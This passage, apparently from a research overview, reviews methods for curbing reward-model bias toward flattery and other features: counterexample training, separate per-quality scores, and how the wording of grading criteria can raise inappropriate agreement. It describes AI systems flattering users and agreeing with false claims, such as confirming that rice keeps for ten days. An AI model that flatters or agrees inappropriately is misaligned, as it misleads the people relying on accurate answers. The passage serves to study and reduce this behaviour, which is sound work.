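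Training on edited counterexamples also had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues added a feature such as jargon to responses that had already lost, then trained the reward model to score the original winners above them. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists. The increases probably occurred because the added feature always appears in the losing response, so the model learns to penalise it even when people like it. The method works best for features that people dislike when nothing else differs between the responses.

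Another option is to give each quality its own score, as Wu and colleagues did for three types of error. A response confirming that rice keeps for ten days would then gain points for supportiveness and lose them for accuracy. But the wording of the criteria behind each score matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to reward flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI judge turn them into grading criteria. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down.

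The weights also need testing whenever a score is added, as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests.
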